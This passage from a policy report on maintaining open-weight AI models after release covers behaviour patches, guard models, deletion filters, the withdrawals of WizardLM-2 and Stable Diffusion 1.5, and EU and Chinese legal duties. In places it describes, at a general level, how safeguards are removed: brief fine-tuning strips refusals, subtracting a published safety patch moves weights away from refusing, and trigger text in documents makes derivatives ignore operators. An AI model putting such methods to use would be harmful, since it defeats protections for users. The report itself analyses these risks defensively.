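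A small Qwen model had the best combination of results, refusing 92.5% of the harmful requests and answering 94.2% of the harmless ones, but its general knowledge score fell by 4.9 points. The tests used 50 harmful requests per model and, apart from a supplementary check on a larger Llama, only models with up to eight billion parameters.

Software maintainers can usually apply one patch after another, as Debian did with its batch of OpenSSL fixes, but patches to a model's behavior may interfere with each other. Arif and colleagues trained two prefixes as patches for Llama 2 7B, one to reduce toxic language and the other to reduce gender bias. With the toxicity prefix alone, 43% of the test prompts still produced toxic text. Averaging the two prefixes raised the rate to 100%, the same as with no patch, and using them side by side gave 83%. The best method for addressing both problems was to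 retrain the toxicity prefix on gender bias while repeating toxicity examples, which gave 58%.

The paper's abstract calls such patches "composable", but these results hardly support that. A steward that has already issued four patches for a model and needs a fifth has to train or adjust all five together and repeat the tests for the earlier flaws, so each new repair takes more work than the last.

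Despite this, a steward could do a lot for a small group of models. In the earlier example, 14 derivatives of a small model ignored their operators' instructions when a document contained certain text. If the developer released corrected weights, the steward could calculate the patch once and try it on each derivative at three strengths. Testing each of the 42 resulting candidates on 400 documents would produce 16,800 answers. The steward would also test them on similar but harmless documents and on some of each owner's tasks. It would then offer owners the versions that passed and tell owners with no passing version that they needed to rebuild.

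### Guard models and ROOST

A guard model reads only text, so it works with any derivative regardless of architecture, compression or lineage. One guard model can protect thousands of models that no single patch would fit. But it can also miss harmful text or flag harmless text. Canesse and colleagues found that the guard model WildGuard agreed with human judgments 92.6% of the time.

Guard models need maintenance too, because people find new ways around them and operators change their rules. ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit launched in February 2025 with support from companies including Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox, supports open tools for this kind of work. In October 2025 OpenAI worked with ROOST to release gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight guard models with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters.

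The guard model takes as input the text to classify and a policy that the operator writes in ordinary language. The operator can therefore change a rule by editing the policy, without retraining the model. OpenAI acknowledged that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of labeled examples may be more accurate, and that guard models of this kind take more time and computing power. A small firm might not want to run a guard model with 20 billion parameters to check an app built on a model with eight billion.

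ROOST runs a community where people who use open safety models can exchange policies and experience. Outsiders can help maintain policies because anyone can read one, suggest better wording and test it on examples. But a flaw in the guard model's own weights is as hard to repair as one in any other open-weight model, and OpenAI still has the training data.

### Apertus and its updated filter

The developers of Apertus, a family of models from the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL, planned from the start for repairs after release. People can ask them to delete personal information that the model may have memorized. In the use policy for the first release, in September 2025, the developers promised to provide a regularly updated file that users could apply as a filter to the answers of copies they had already downloaded. They "strongly" advised users to download the file every six months.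 According to the model card, no filter was available yet at launch.

The file was to contain hashes of the information covered by deletion requests. A program can hash each name or phone number in an answer and remove any whose hash appears in the file. The developers can then distribute the file without including the personal details themselves. This gives phone numbers limited protection, because there are few enough of them for someone to hash every possible number and compare the results. Exact matching also misses a name with a different spelling or an added initial.

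Downloading the file every six months, as advised, is slow for someone whose address the model reveals. If deletion requests arrive evenly through the year and a user follows that schedule, a request takes effect in that user's copy after three months on average. An automatic daily check would be easy to build and would shorten the delay to however long the developers take to update the file.

The design suits open-weight models because one file can serve the original and every derivative, including compressed and merged ones, without anyone having to retrain or trace them. A company that receives the file also has a clear instruction to follow. But the information stays in the weights, and users can still extract it by running the model without the filter.

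### How well safeguards survive further training

A repair built into the weights is only slightly harder to remove than a filter. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document from the Chinese organizations Concordia AI and Z.AI, that a small amount of further training can often remove a model's refusals or bring back knowledge that developers had tried to make it forget. In many cases, those attempts had only hidden the knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* likewise describes current methods as quick and easy to undo.

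Researchers have designed training methods to resist tampering. Casper and colleagues note that the inventors often report strong resistance, but outside testers break the defenses much sooner. When a defense lasts longer, the model tends to lose general knowledge and fluency. Filtering the training data resists tampering better, but it can't help a model that is already public.

Safeguards also weaken by accident, as they did in nearly all of Seth and colleagues' models, so a steward can't assume that a patched derivative will stay safe. If the owner later fine-tunes the model on new clinic notes, someone has to run the tests again.

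### Willing users and hostile ones

The firm that makes the clinic app wants a model that works and has no wish to remove a patch, so it hardly matters here that an expert could undo one in an afternoon. If fine-tuning has weakened the model's safeguards, the firm probably doesn't know. How useful a repair is to the firm depends on whether it hears about the repair, whether its app still works afterward and how much testing it has to do.

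A repair can also restrain hostile users if someone else holds the weights. If the firm runs the model on its own server, users of the app can type anything but can't switch off the guard model or subtract the patch. Han and Takahashi designed their adapter for this situation, but they tested it only on fixed lists of prompts, not against attackers who adapt to the defense. Arif and colleagues did test against such attackers, and their patched models resisted about as well as the safer reference model.

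Someone who downloads a model to misuse it is under no such restraint. The UK AI Security Institute still recommends releasing models with filters, because they prevent accidents, stop people with little technical skill and give other developers something to build on. But filters shouldn't count as protection against a capable attacker.

Publishing a patch may even help a hostile user. Subtracting the toy patch from the base model gives (2, 1) − (1, −1) = (1, 2), the weights of derivative B, which is further from refusing the harmful request than the base is. Han and Takahashi warn that people could use published safety directions in this way. The added risk is probably small for ordinary refusals, since anyone with the public base model can find the direction in minutes. The risk is larger when the patch repairs a flaw that few people know about, because attackers can compare the old and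 new weights for clues, as they could with the PHP files that Chainguard shipped early. In that case the steward should give the owners of the main derivatives time to prepare their own repairs, then release everything on the same day.

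## Withdrawing a released model: Stable Diffusion 1.5 and WizardLM-2

A developer can stop offering a model that isn't worth repairing or that has faults no patch can reliably remove. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers deleted a chat model, WizardLM-2, within hours of publishing it. That August the company Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that people were downloading millions of times a month. Copies of both are still on Hugging Face.

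The developers could not have eliminated either model, but withdrawing a model can still discourage new projects from adopting it, inform people who already use it, and keep someone with a passing interest in misusing it from finding it in their first search. Deleting the official page helps with some of these aims and hinders others.

### WizardLM-2: deleted within hours

A team at Microsoft Research Asia announced WizardLM-2 on April 15, 2024. The largest version, with 141 billion parameters, was a fine-tune of a model from Mistral. According to a report by The Information, excerpted by Slashdot, Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board must approve every model before publication and tests whether the model can carry out harmful tasks such as creating violent or disturbing content. The team had not completed this process. In an April 16 apology quoted by Android Authority, the researchers said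 they had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing and were now finishing it quickly.

404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. One of them, under the name alpindale, posted the largest version on April 16, the day of the apology. The model card lists the license as Apache 2.0, so Microsoft had little basis to object.

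Hosting companies kept the model too. OctoAI, which ran open models for paying customers, put WizardLM-2 online at almost the same time as Microsoft deleted it. Within days, OctoAI had arranged for another company, Vijil, to test it for toxic language with 9,900 prompts. Averaged over nine categories, WizardLM-2 passed 98.3% of the tests and the Mistral model it came from passed 89.5%. OctoAI reported a score of 92.9% for an older Mistral chat model, but that model's nine results average 98.5%, about the same as WizardLM-2's.

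The results suggest that the copies were no more toxic than other models people could already download. These results don't replace Microsoft's review, because toxic language is only part of what the board looks for, and OctoAI had a commercial interest in a good score.

The deletion broke very little, since hardly anyone had built on the model yet. People who wanted the model could still get it. In July 2026, more than two years later, alpindale's copy showed 9,808 downloads in the previous month (Hugging Face's *WizardLM-2-8x22B*), and Featherless hosts the same copy as a service (*WizardLM-2-8x22B*, 2024). The WizardLM account on Hugging Face lists no public models.

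Microsoft also gave up its best means of reaching users when it deleted the WizardLM-2 page. By then, the people running the model were getting it from alpindale, who had no duty to pass on a warning if Microsoft's own test had found a problem.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5: deleted after two years

Runway published Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022. Stability AI, which had paid for the computing, asked Hugging Face to take the model down, calling it a leak of its intellectual property. In *🚩 Report : Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face's julien-c flagged the model as disputed and asked both companies to explain themselves publicly. Stability AI's lawyers then withdrew the request, and the model stayed up.

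In December 2023, researchers at Stanford found hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset of more than five billion images and captions that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and similar models (Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*). As quoted by 404 Media, the Stanford paper concluded that the images probably had some influence on the models, but that a model could also produce such material by combining what it had learned about sexual activity and about children. Removing the illegal images from the training data might therefore not have stopped the models from producing such material.

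LAION, the non-profit that compiled the dataset, took it offline at once. Eight months later it released a new version, having removed more than 2,000 links to suspected abuse images. Nobody could clean Stable Diffusion 1.5 that way, because deleting a picture from a dataset doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, wanted ordinary sites to remove the model. "Legitimate platforms can stop offering versions of it for download," he told Fortune (2023).

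Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face on Thursday, August 29, 2024. The next day, it called the removal a "planned deprecation of research models and code that have not been actively maintained", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The statement, as ABC News quotes it, does not mention abuse images. David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked Runway a few days earlier why the model was still public.

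*Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (IEEE Spectrum, 2024) describes the removal as "seemingly in response" to these questions. The timing supports that explanation but doesn't prove it. Hugging Face said it had not taken the model down and referred the questioners to Runway, which didn't answer. Stability AI, which had once claimed the model as its property, now stressed that it had neither released nor maintained it.

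The stated reason for withdrawing a model matters because users act on it. Users who hear that a model is unmaintained may reasonably switch to a copy, but hearing that it is unusually good at producing illegal images of children gives them a reason to stop offering it in a public app.

### What broke, and what people can still download

The model had more than 6 million downloads from Hugging Face in the month before its removal, according to IEEE Spectrum. Many programs contained its address, `runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5`, and requests to that address then failed.

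Some programs that loaded other models failed too. Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for running image generators, can load a model from a single file, but it then needs a second source that describes how the model's parts fit together. For models of this family, that source was Runway's page. Dhruv Nair, who works on the library, told users that a program would still work if it had already saved Runway's files. Everyone else could point Diffusers to another repository of the same type, such as the derivative DreamShaper, while the library's developers worked on a fix.

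Each dependent project then had to be repaired separately. *Change model repo id*, by the Hugging Face employee hysts, redirected one program to a copy of the model on another account. At the end of September, *Update SD1.5 code samples as runawayml/stable-diffusion-v-1-5 is deprecated* (CaioXapelaum, 2024) proposed correcting the sample code for a ByteDance model. The *stable-diffusion-v1.5* page in the documentation for Xinference, a tool for running models, continued to list the deleted address.

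Copies of the model were easy to find. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* describes one as a mirror of the "now deprecated" original with no connection to Runway. An archive copy was soon among Hugging Face's most downloaded models. Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, also still hosted the model and hundreds of derivatives. Civitai told IEEE Spectrum that it didn't know what data the model's developers had used and would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse.

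Runway's removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5 therefore disrupted ordinary programs more than it hindered abusers. Hugging Face's staff were directing users to a copy of the model, and anyone who wanted to make illegal images could follow the same directions.

Stability AI's own older models disappeared in late 2025. Stability AI's *stable-diffusion-2-1-base* still listed its files that September. By mid-December, a student reported in *Repository Not Found for url* that an online course exercise no longer worked because it could not fetch Stable Diffusion 2. The error message gave no reason for the removal and didn't suggest a replacement. The exercise should have used a copy saved on the course's own system, but the student couldn't find the folder. Microsoft's catalogue for cloud customers still listed version 2.1 in March 2026 (Microsoft's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*).

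### How software registries withdraw a version

Software developers had a similar shock on March 22, 2016, when the programmer Azer Koçulu deleted more than 250 of his packages from npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. He was angry that npm had given one of his package names to a company called Kik. One of the deleted packages, left-pad, was 11 lines of code that added spaces or other characters to the start of a piece of text. Thousands of projects depended on it, mostly through other packages, and their builds failed.

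Another programmer published an equivalent package within about ten minutes, but it had a different version number, so it didn't help projects that required version 0.0.3. npm restored the deleted version about two and a half hours after the trouble began. Programs that pointed to Runway's account had the same problem in 2024, because they couldn't use an identical file at another address until somebody updated the address they pointed to.

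npm then limited deletion. Today a maintainer can delete a package in its first 72 hours if no other package in the registry depends on it. After that, it must also have a single owner and fewer than 300 downloads in the past week. If Hugging Face had such a rule, Microsoft could probably have deleted WizardLM-2, but Runway could not have deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5 without the site's agreement.

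That would prevent accidents like left-pad, but it could also keep a dangerous model online because it was popular. npm handles malicious packages separately. It removes them itself and often leaves a placeholder under the old name, which stops an impostor from taking the name and can include a notice of what happened. A hub could similarly remove a withdrawn model's weights but keep its page, with the reason for the withdrawal and a list of file hashes.

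Most faulty versions don't need deleting. The package registries for Rust (crates.io) and Python (PyPI) let maintainers "yank" a version, which steers new users away from it but leaves the file in place. If a maintainer yanks version 1.4.2, a new project that accepts any version from 1.4 onward gets a different one, while an existing project that has recorded 1.4.2 as its exact version still gets it. On PyPI, the maintainer can attach a reason, which the installer shows to anyone who downloads the version anyway.

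Yanking would need some changes to work for models, because most programs request a model by name, without a version range. The hub can't easily distinguish a new developer's request from that of a clinic's server that has downloaded the model every morning for a year. It could remove the model from search results and recommendations but keep answering requests, adding a warning that the download library prints in the program's log. After a notice period, it could require requests to specify an exact commit. Developers of existing projects could add one line to keep using the model, while new users would have to choose the withdrawn model deliberately.

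### End-of-support notices and OpenEoX

An end-of-support notice gives the date after which a supplier will stop fixing a product. Debian gives such a date for each release. The product still works after that date, and the notice gives users time to move to something else or pay somebody for longer support.

Companies that host AI models already publish similar notices. Adobe's *Generative AI model retirement* lists each model's deprecation date, such as July 23, 2026 for OpenAI's Sora 2. Adobe gives low usage, quality concerns, expired contracts and the end of the provider's support as possible reasons. Customers have to act on these notices because Adobe can remove the model from its products.

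Every supplier writes such notices in its own way, so a company that uses thousands of products has to collect the dates by hand. OpenEoX, a project at the standards body OASIS, is developing a common machine-readable format. Suppliers would use it to publish the dates when sales, security fixes and all support for a product will end. A customer's software could then compare those dates with the customer's inventory.

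The companies behind OpenEoX, including Cisco and Microsoft, focused mainly on hardware and conventional software. Its list of dates could also describe a model, but few developers of open-weight models promise to support them for a set time, so there is usually no date to publish. A clinic that uses a medical derivative also couldn't learn from a notice about the original model who, if anyone, supports that derivative.

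### Matching the method to the aim

| Method | New use | Current users | Casual access | Elimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-of-support notice | Discourages people who read it | Gives them time to plan | No effect | No |
| Yanking, adapted for models | Discourages it strongly | Warns those whose programs contact the hub | Adds a small obstacle | No |
| Deletion from one hub | Discourages it until a copy ranks as high in searches | Breaks some programs, usually without an explanation | Reduces it briefly | No |
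| Removal from several hubs, with a public notice | Discourages it | Tells those who look for the reason | Reduces it for longer | No |

Removing a model from several hubs is the best way to cut casual access, though each hub would have to decide which derivatives had the same fault. Runway acted alone and the copies stayed up, so its removal is weak evidence about what a coordinated removal could do.

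None of these methods eliminates a model, and even a legal recall reaches only the people and companies a government can find. Mcmurchie (2026), in *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, argues that an old model can become more dangerous over time, because its safeguards stay the same while people get better at defeating them. The essay's examples are speculative, but its argument is a reason to be careful before release, when the developer still has the only copy.

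Informing current users takes less effort, and developers have neglected it. Research on software suggests how to do it. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a study of people who objected to losing GPT-4o, reviews work on programming interfaces that recommends deprecating a feature before removing it, giving the people who use it enough warning and naming an alternative. Runway announced a "deprecation" after the files had gone, too late for a warning to be useful.

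Warnings alone have a poor record, however. *When the Model Retires* (2026) cites findings that Java developers largely ignore deprecation warnings and never update most of their uses of deprecated features. A warning about a model would probably work better if it described a specific risk and a remedy, such as adding a filter or switching to a tested replacement. Some web services turn off an old feature for a few minutes at a time before removing it, so that operators who never read warnings notice the failure while they can still fix it.

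### Deprecating a model whose developer has left

Only a model's owner can accept Hugging Face's new-version banner, so if the owner stops responding, an old model can stay on the site for years without any notice. Someone else would need the authority to label it, and the amount of evidence they need should depend on what they claim in the label.

| Label | What it tells users | Evidence it should need | Who could apply it |
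|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | Nobody is known to be fixing this version | No reply from the owner after repeated attempts over 90 days, and no other maintainer | The hub or a foundation |
| Not recommended | A known flaw outweighs the reasons for choosing it | Repeatable tests on the exact file, with failure rates, and a replacement tested on similar tasks | A foundation, after public comment |
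| Withdrawn | The hub no longer offers the files | Serious harm that removal would probably reduce | The owner or the hub |

The 90 days are only a suggestion. Debian has a team that looks for maintainers who have gone missing. The pressure on xz's maintainer showed why nobody should treat a slow reply as abandonment. A mistaken "unsupported" label does little harm if the owner can remove it by resuming work, but a mistaken "not recommended" label could drive away a small developer's users, so the body that applies it should publish the tests and hear appeals.

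A foundation doesn't need permission from the weights' owner to publish its opinion. It can keep its own list of deprecated models, with their hashes. If Hugging Face agrees to put a notice on the model's page, the notice should name the foundation so that readers don't attribute it to the developer.

A foundation could have labeled Stable Diffusion 1.5 "unsupported" as soon as Runway confirmed that it had stopped maintaining the model. The Stanford findings would have supported a "not recommended" label for public image apps from December 2023, eight months before the page disappeared. A museum studying the history of image generators could reasonably have ignored that label.

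### Objections to deprecation

Researchers need old models to check published results. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) used only open-weight models because their weights would not change after the study, as a hosted model's might. But fixed weights help later researchers only if the weights are still available.

*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that a month after its experiments, the service that had run the models withdrew four of the eight in the main comparison, so nobody could rerun the study as specified. One of the four, Gemma 3 12B, has open weights, so a reviewer could still download it and repeat much of the work, although the service may have run a compressed version or used different settings. The service made the retirement clear by returning an error code that means "gone", with the date and a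 reference number, whereas a deleted model on Hugging Face just appears not to exist.

This objection is strong against deletion but weak against deprecation, which leaves the files in place. If a hub has to remove a model, an archive could keep a copy and let researchers apply to use it. That wouldn't suit a model that reproduces illegal images, because the archive and the researchers might be breaking the law.

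Developers could also publish everything needed to train a model again. Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026) did this in *Project Greenhouse* for a small model that ranks search results, using only public data and, for most of the work, no more than a handful of graphics processors. Repeating the training of a large chat model would cost far more. Public data can also disappear. LAION took the original dataset for Stable Diffusion 1.5 offline in December 2023.

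Labelling a model deprecated can force companies to replace it in their products even if it still works for them. A hospital's purchasing rules, for example, may forbid unsupported software, so the clinic app's makers would have to switch models. A long notice period helps, and so does a label that covers only the affected uses. The label will sometimes still cost the makers money, which is justified if the flaw could hurt patients. If the only problem is that the developer no longer maintains the model, the makers should be able to keep it by showing that they pay someone else to do so.

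Critics may also suspect that a developer calls a model "deprecated" to sell its replacement. Adobe's list of reasons shows that companies retire models for commercial reasons as well as for safety. A developer that sells access to its latest model gains when customers leave an old free one, and a hub owned by NVIDIA would gain if the replacement needed more powerful chips. These incentives are a good reason to require published tests before a developer or hub labels a model "not recommended".

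The incentive is harder to remove from the label "unsupported", because a developer can make that label true by stopping work. But users of open weights can keep running the files, and another group can take over maintenance if the license allows it. The people who protested against the loss of GPT-4o could do neither, because OpenAI held the only copies.

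## Legal duties after release: EU law and Chinese guidance

Runway and Microsoft decided for themselves when to stop offering a model and what to tell its users. Two European Union laws now limit that freedom for companies that supply software or AI models in Europe. The Cyber Resilience Act covers product security and creates a legal category for organizations that look after open-source software. The AI Act covers AI systems and the general-purpose models they run on. China, home to many of the leading open-weight developers, has binding rules for AI services but mostly gives advice about open models.

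### The open-source software steward

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires companies that sell software or connected devices to keep them secure for years. Organizations that give software away can instead qualify as "open-source software stewards", which have lighter duties.

A steward must be an organization, so an individual volunteer can't be one. It must give particular open-source products sustained support and keep them viable, for example by hosting the code, governing the project or steering its development. Those products must be intended for commercial use, such as inclusion in other companies' software. OpenSSF's *OSS and the CRA* (2025) suggests that OpenSSF might be the steward of Sigstore, the service developers can use to sign models.

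An organization can be the steward of one program and the manufacturer of another. The European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), a draft from March, applies this even to two versions of one program. A company that sells one version and gives the other away is the manufacturer of the paid version and can be the steward of the free one.

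Every steward must write a security policy that encourages the project's developers to handle vulnerabilities well and share what they learn. It must also cooperate with national market surveillance authorities, the agencies that check products on sale, and show them the policy if they ask. According to the Commission's draft, a steward's reporting duties depend on the kind of support it gives.

| What the steward provides | What it must report |
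|---|---|
| Only branding, governance, events or fundraising | Nothing, though it should tell the project's maintainers about attacks it learns of |
| Servers and other systems used for development | Severe security incidents that affect those systems |
| Engineers who work on the software | Vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting |

Authorities can't fine a steward for breaking any of these rules, but they can require it to correct the problem, under a provision quoted in OpenSSF's *OSS Stewards Obligations Checklist*.

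The Act entered into force in December 2024, but most of its duties begin on December 11, 2027. Manufacturers had to start reporting attacks earlier, on September 11, 2026. The article on stewards is not among the exceptions to the 2027 date, so on a literal reading, stewards have no duties under the Act, including reporting, until then.

### The heavier duties of manufacturers

A manufacturer is a person or company that markets a product under its own name, whether or not customers pay for it. It has the following duties to its users, none of which apply to a steward. It must assess the product's security risks before release. It must then fix vulnerabilities without delay and provide free security updates for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Each update must stay available for at least ten years. The manufacturer must also show customers the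 month and year in which support ends.

When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it has 24 hours to send an early warning to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A fuller notice is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The manufacturer must also tell affected users. Cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) reports that the 24-hour and 72-hour periods start once an initial assessment makes the manufacturer reasonably certain of the exploitation. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, according to *AI in every product*, a summary by the law firm CMS.

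The rules on components matter most for open models. A manufacturer is responsible for the security of its product, including any open-source parts. If it finds a flaw in one of those parts, it must tell the maintainer and share any fix it writes. A company that repaired its own copy of Log4j in 2021 could keep the repair to itself, but from December 2027 a company selling a product containing Log4j in the EU will have to offer such a repair to Log4j's maintainers.

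Manufacturers may limit their repairs to the latest version of a program if users can move to it free of charge and without paying to adapt their hardware and software. A new model can easily meet the first condition. The second is harder to judge, because the main cost of changing models is often retesting the product, and it isn't clear whether that counts as adaptation.

The Act could also bring stewards some income. The Commission may set up voluntary programs that attest to the security of open-source components, and manufacturers, users or public agencies could pay for the assessments. A foundation could use such a program to charge the companies that depend on its work without charging for the software.

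### Whether weights count as open-source software

To be the steward of a model, a foundation would have to show that the model is "free and open-source software". The Act defines this as software with a license that lets anyone use, change and share it, and with openly available source code. Many open-weight models meet the license condition because they are released under Apache 2.0.

The second is a problem because a weight file may not be software. Under the Commission's draft guidance, software consists of computer code, which generally means either instructions that a processor executes or text in a programming language. A weight file contains neither. It holds numbers that another program reads.

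According to the draft, people need source code because they can't practically modify or reuse a program without it. One can reasonably argue that weights already serve much of that purpose, since people modify them every day without the training data. Zhou's supporters at Debian disagreed, and their view is stronger for security because a clean rebuild needs the training data.

The classification could matter a lot to a company that gives weights away and earns its money elsewhere. The table shows the likely results, based on the Act and the draft guidance.

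| If authorities treat the weights as | The company is probably |
|---|---|
| Something other than software | Free of duties under the Act for the weights |
| Open-source software | A steward, with light duties and no fines |
| Software whose source code is not open | A manufacturer, if it supplies the weights as part of its business |

The third result follows because the Act's special treatment of unpaid software applies only to open-source software. Other products can count as commercial even when they are free, so the company could have to provide five years of security fixes for a file it gives away.

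The Commission published its final guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) in July 2026, with 67 practical examples. The guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the CRA authoritatively. The draft had left the relationship between the CRA and the AI Act for possible later guidance. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* still lists steward status among an industry coalition's unresolved concerns. A foundation that wants to maintain weights should therefore not count on being a steward under the CRA.

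A foundation's position is much safer if it maintains the programs that run models. These have source code, so the Linux Foundation could be a steward of PyTorch in the ordinary way. Hugging Face is protected separately because hosting other people's products on an open repository doesn't by itself amount to supplying them on the market.

A foundation that did qualify as a steward would take on duties toward the authorities, but it wouldn't gain access to a developer's training data or any control over derivatives.

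### The AI Act's exemption for open models

The AI Act applies more directly to weights. Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that it covers AI models whether or not they connect to anything, while the Cyber Resilience Act covers only products with a data connection. The AI Act's duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a general-purpose model and supplies it in the EU, including by download from abroad.

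A provider must normally keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build on the model about its abilities and limits, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. To qualify, they must meet the conditions in the European Commission's guidelines (2025) on the license, making money from the model, and publishing the weights, architecture and information on use.

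The provider doesn't have to publish the training data itself. A model can therefore be open source under the AI Act but fail the Cyber Resilience Act's test, which requires source code. This is awkward for a company complying with both laws, although each definition makes some sense for its own purpose.

The exemption also means developers don't have to prepare the full set of information that other providers must supply to companies building on their models. A steward would want this record, and those companies need it to understand a model's limits and integrate the model. The published architecture and instructions replace only part of it.

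The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", according to Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Providers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect them against theft and tampering, and report serious incidents.

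These duties continue after release, when an open-weight developer can do much less to meet them. Özcan and colleagues found that the voluntary Code of Practice, which helps providers comply, recognizes that open models are hard to monitor. It instead encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users. This is realistic, but if a flaw is discovered two years later, the people who hold copies of the model are largely left to deal with it.

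Providers have extra time, until August 2, 2027, to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Many of the weights that people still build on come from these older models.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

Someone who modifies a model can become the provider of the modified model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. The modifier then takes on a provider's duties, but only for the modification.

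Fine-tuning almost never comes close to this line. A common estimate of training computation is six operations for each parameter and each token, a short piece of text. For a model with eight billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, this gives:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

One third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. A firm that fine-tunes the whole model on 50 million tokens uses 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, so it would have to do 100,000 times as much training to become a provider. If the developer hasn't disclosed its training computation, the guidelines use a third of 10²³ operations for ordinary general-purpose models, and the firm would still have to do about 14,000 times as much training to reach that threshold.

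A fixed threshold is easy to apply, and it spares hobbyists and small firms duties designed for large developers. But the computing power used to change a model is a poor measure of the effect on safety, since even light fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. For nearly all the derivatives on Hugging Face, the threshold means that nobody owes a model provider's duties for the changes.

The firm may still have duties for the product it builds, which the Act calls an AI system. These duties are heaviest for "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, postponing the deadlines for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains.

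The same amendments strengthened the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the office now has sole responsibility for AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. If another company developed the model, a national authority normally supervises the system. A flaw that passes from the model to the system can therefore involve two regulators.

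### What a recall could do

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, test a model, and ask its provider to reduce a risk. Where necessary, it can ask the provider to restrict the model's supply, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that have built on a model can complain to the AI Office if they believe its provider is breaking the law.

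The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems but not for models. Withdrawing a system means stopping its further supply. Recalling it means getting it returned, taking it out of service or disabling it. A company that hosts its own model could do all of this quickly.

An open-weight developer could take down its official page, ask other sites to remove exact copies, publish the files' hashes and tell known users to stop using the model. Other copies would remain, as they did with Stable Diffusion 1.5. An order to the developer also wouldn't automatically bind people who had made derivatives.

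A recall could have more effect on businesses. A bank or software company would probably not want to keep using a model that the Commission had declared unsafe, and authorities could act separately against products that contained the model. But someone running the model for personal use has no duties as a deployer under the AI Act, and a criminal would ignore the recall.

The threat of a recall may therefore be more useful before release than after. A developer that expects to sell other services in Europe has reason to test a model carefully if a bad release could lead to a fine. By December 2026 the Commission had held these powers for only four months, so it was too early to tell how it would use them on a model that people had already copied.

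### China's rules and recommendations

China's main binding rules on generative AI are the Interim Measures of 2023, which cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They apply to both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues found that they deal mostly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights. A developer that runs a chatbot in mainland China must correct it if it produces illegal content, but the measures don't require the developer to repair weights that a foreign company has downloaded.

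TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, gives broader advice. It first published its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and released version 3.0 in September 2026. Tse and colleagues report that, for open models, the committee recommends that developers and open-source communities work more closely together to strengthen the rules on disclosing risks, define prohibited uses clearly, and settle who has which security obligations to prevent misuse.

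If a developer and a community such as a model hub agreed in advance who would announce a flaw, a coordinator would at least know whom to contact. But the recommendation, as Tse and colleagues summarize it, sets no deadline for fixing a flaw and no minimum period of support.

A TC260 framework is guidance and doesn't create legal duties on its own, but Chinese regulators sometimes rely on the committee's documents. In 2024 TC260 published detailed security requirements for generative AI services, and companies used them to prepare the assessments they needed before offering a service to the public. If regulators treated the advice on open models in the same way, developers doing business in China would find it hard to ignore.

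A less-discussed set of Chinese rules may matter more for security flaws. Since September 2021, suppliers of network products in China have had to report vulnerabilities in those products to the industry ministry within two days. They must also fix the flaws promptly and tell affected users, including downstream manufacturers, if those users need to install an update. It isn't clear whether a weight file counts as a network product, but software for running models probably does.

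These rules also bar anyone from giving details of an undisclosed vulnerability to a foreign organization or person other than the product's supplier. A Chinese developer could therefore hesitate to send a private report to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. Companies have had reason to be careful since the Log4Shell flaw. After an Alibaba engineer reported it to Apache, Chinese media said the ministry had suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company hadn't promptly told the ministry.

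### A German firm and a Chinese base model

Suppose a Chinese company publishes an eight-billion-parameter model under the Apache 2.0 license. A firm in Munich fine-tunes it on 50 million tokens of business letters and builds it into a program that customers install to summarize email and draft replies. The firm first offers the program in January 2028, by which time the Cyber Resilience Act applies in full.

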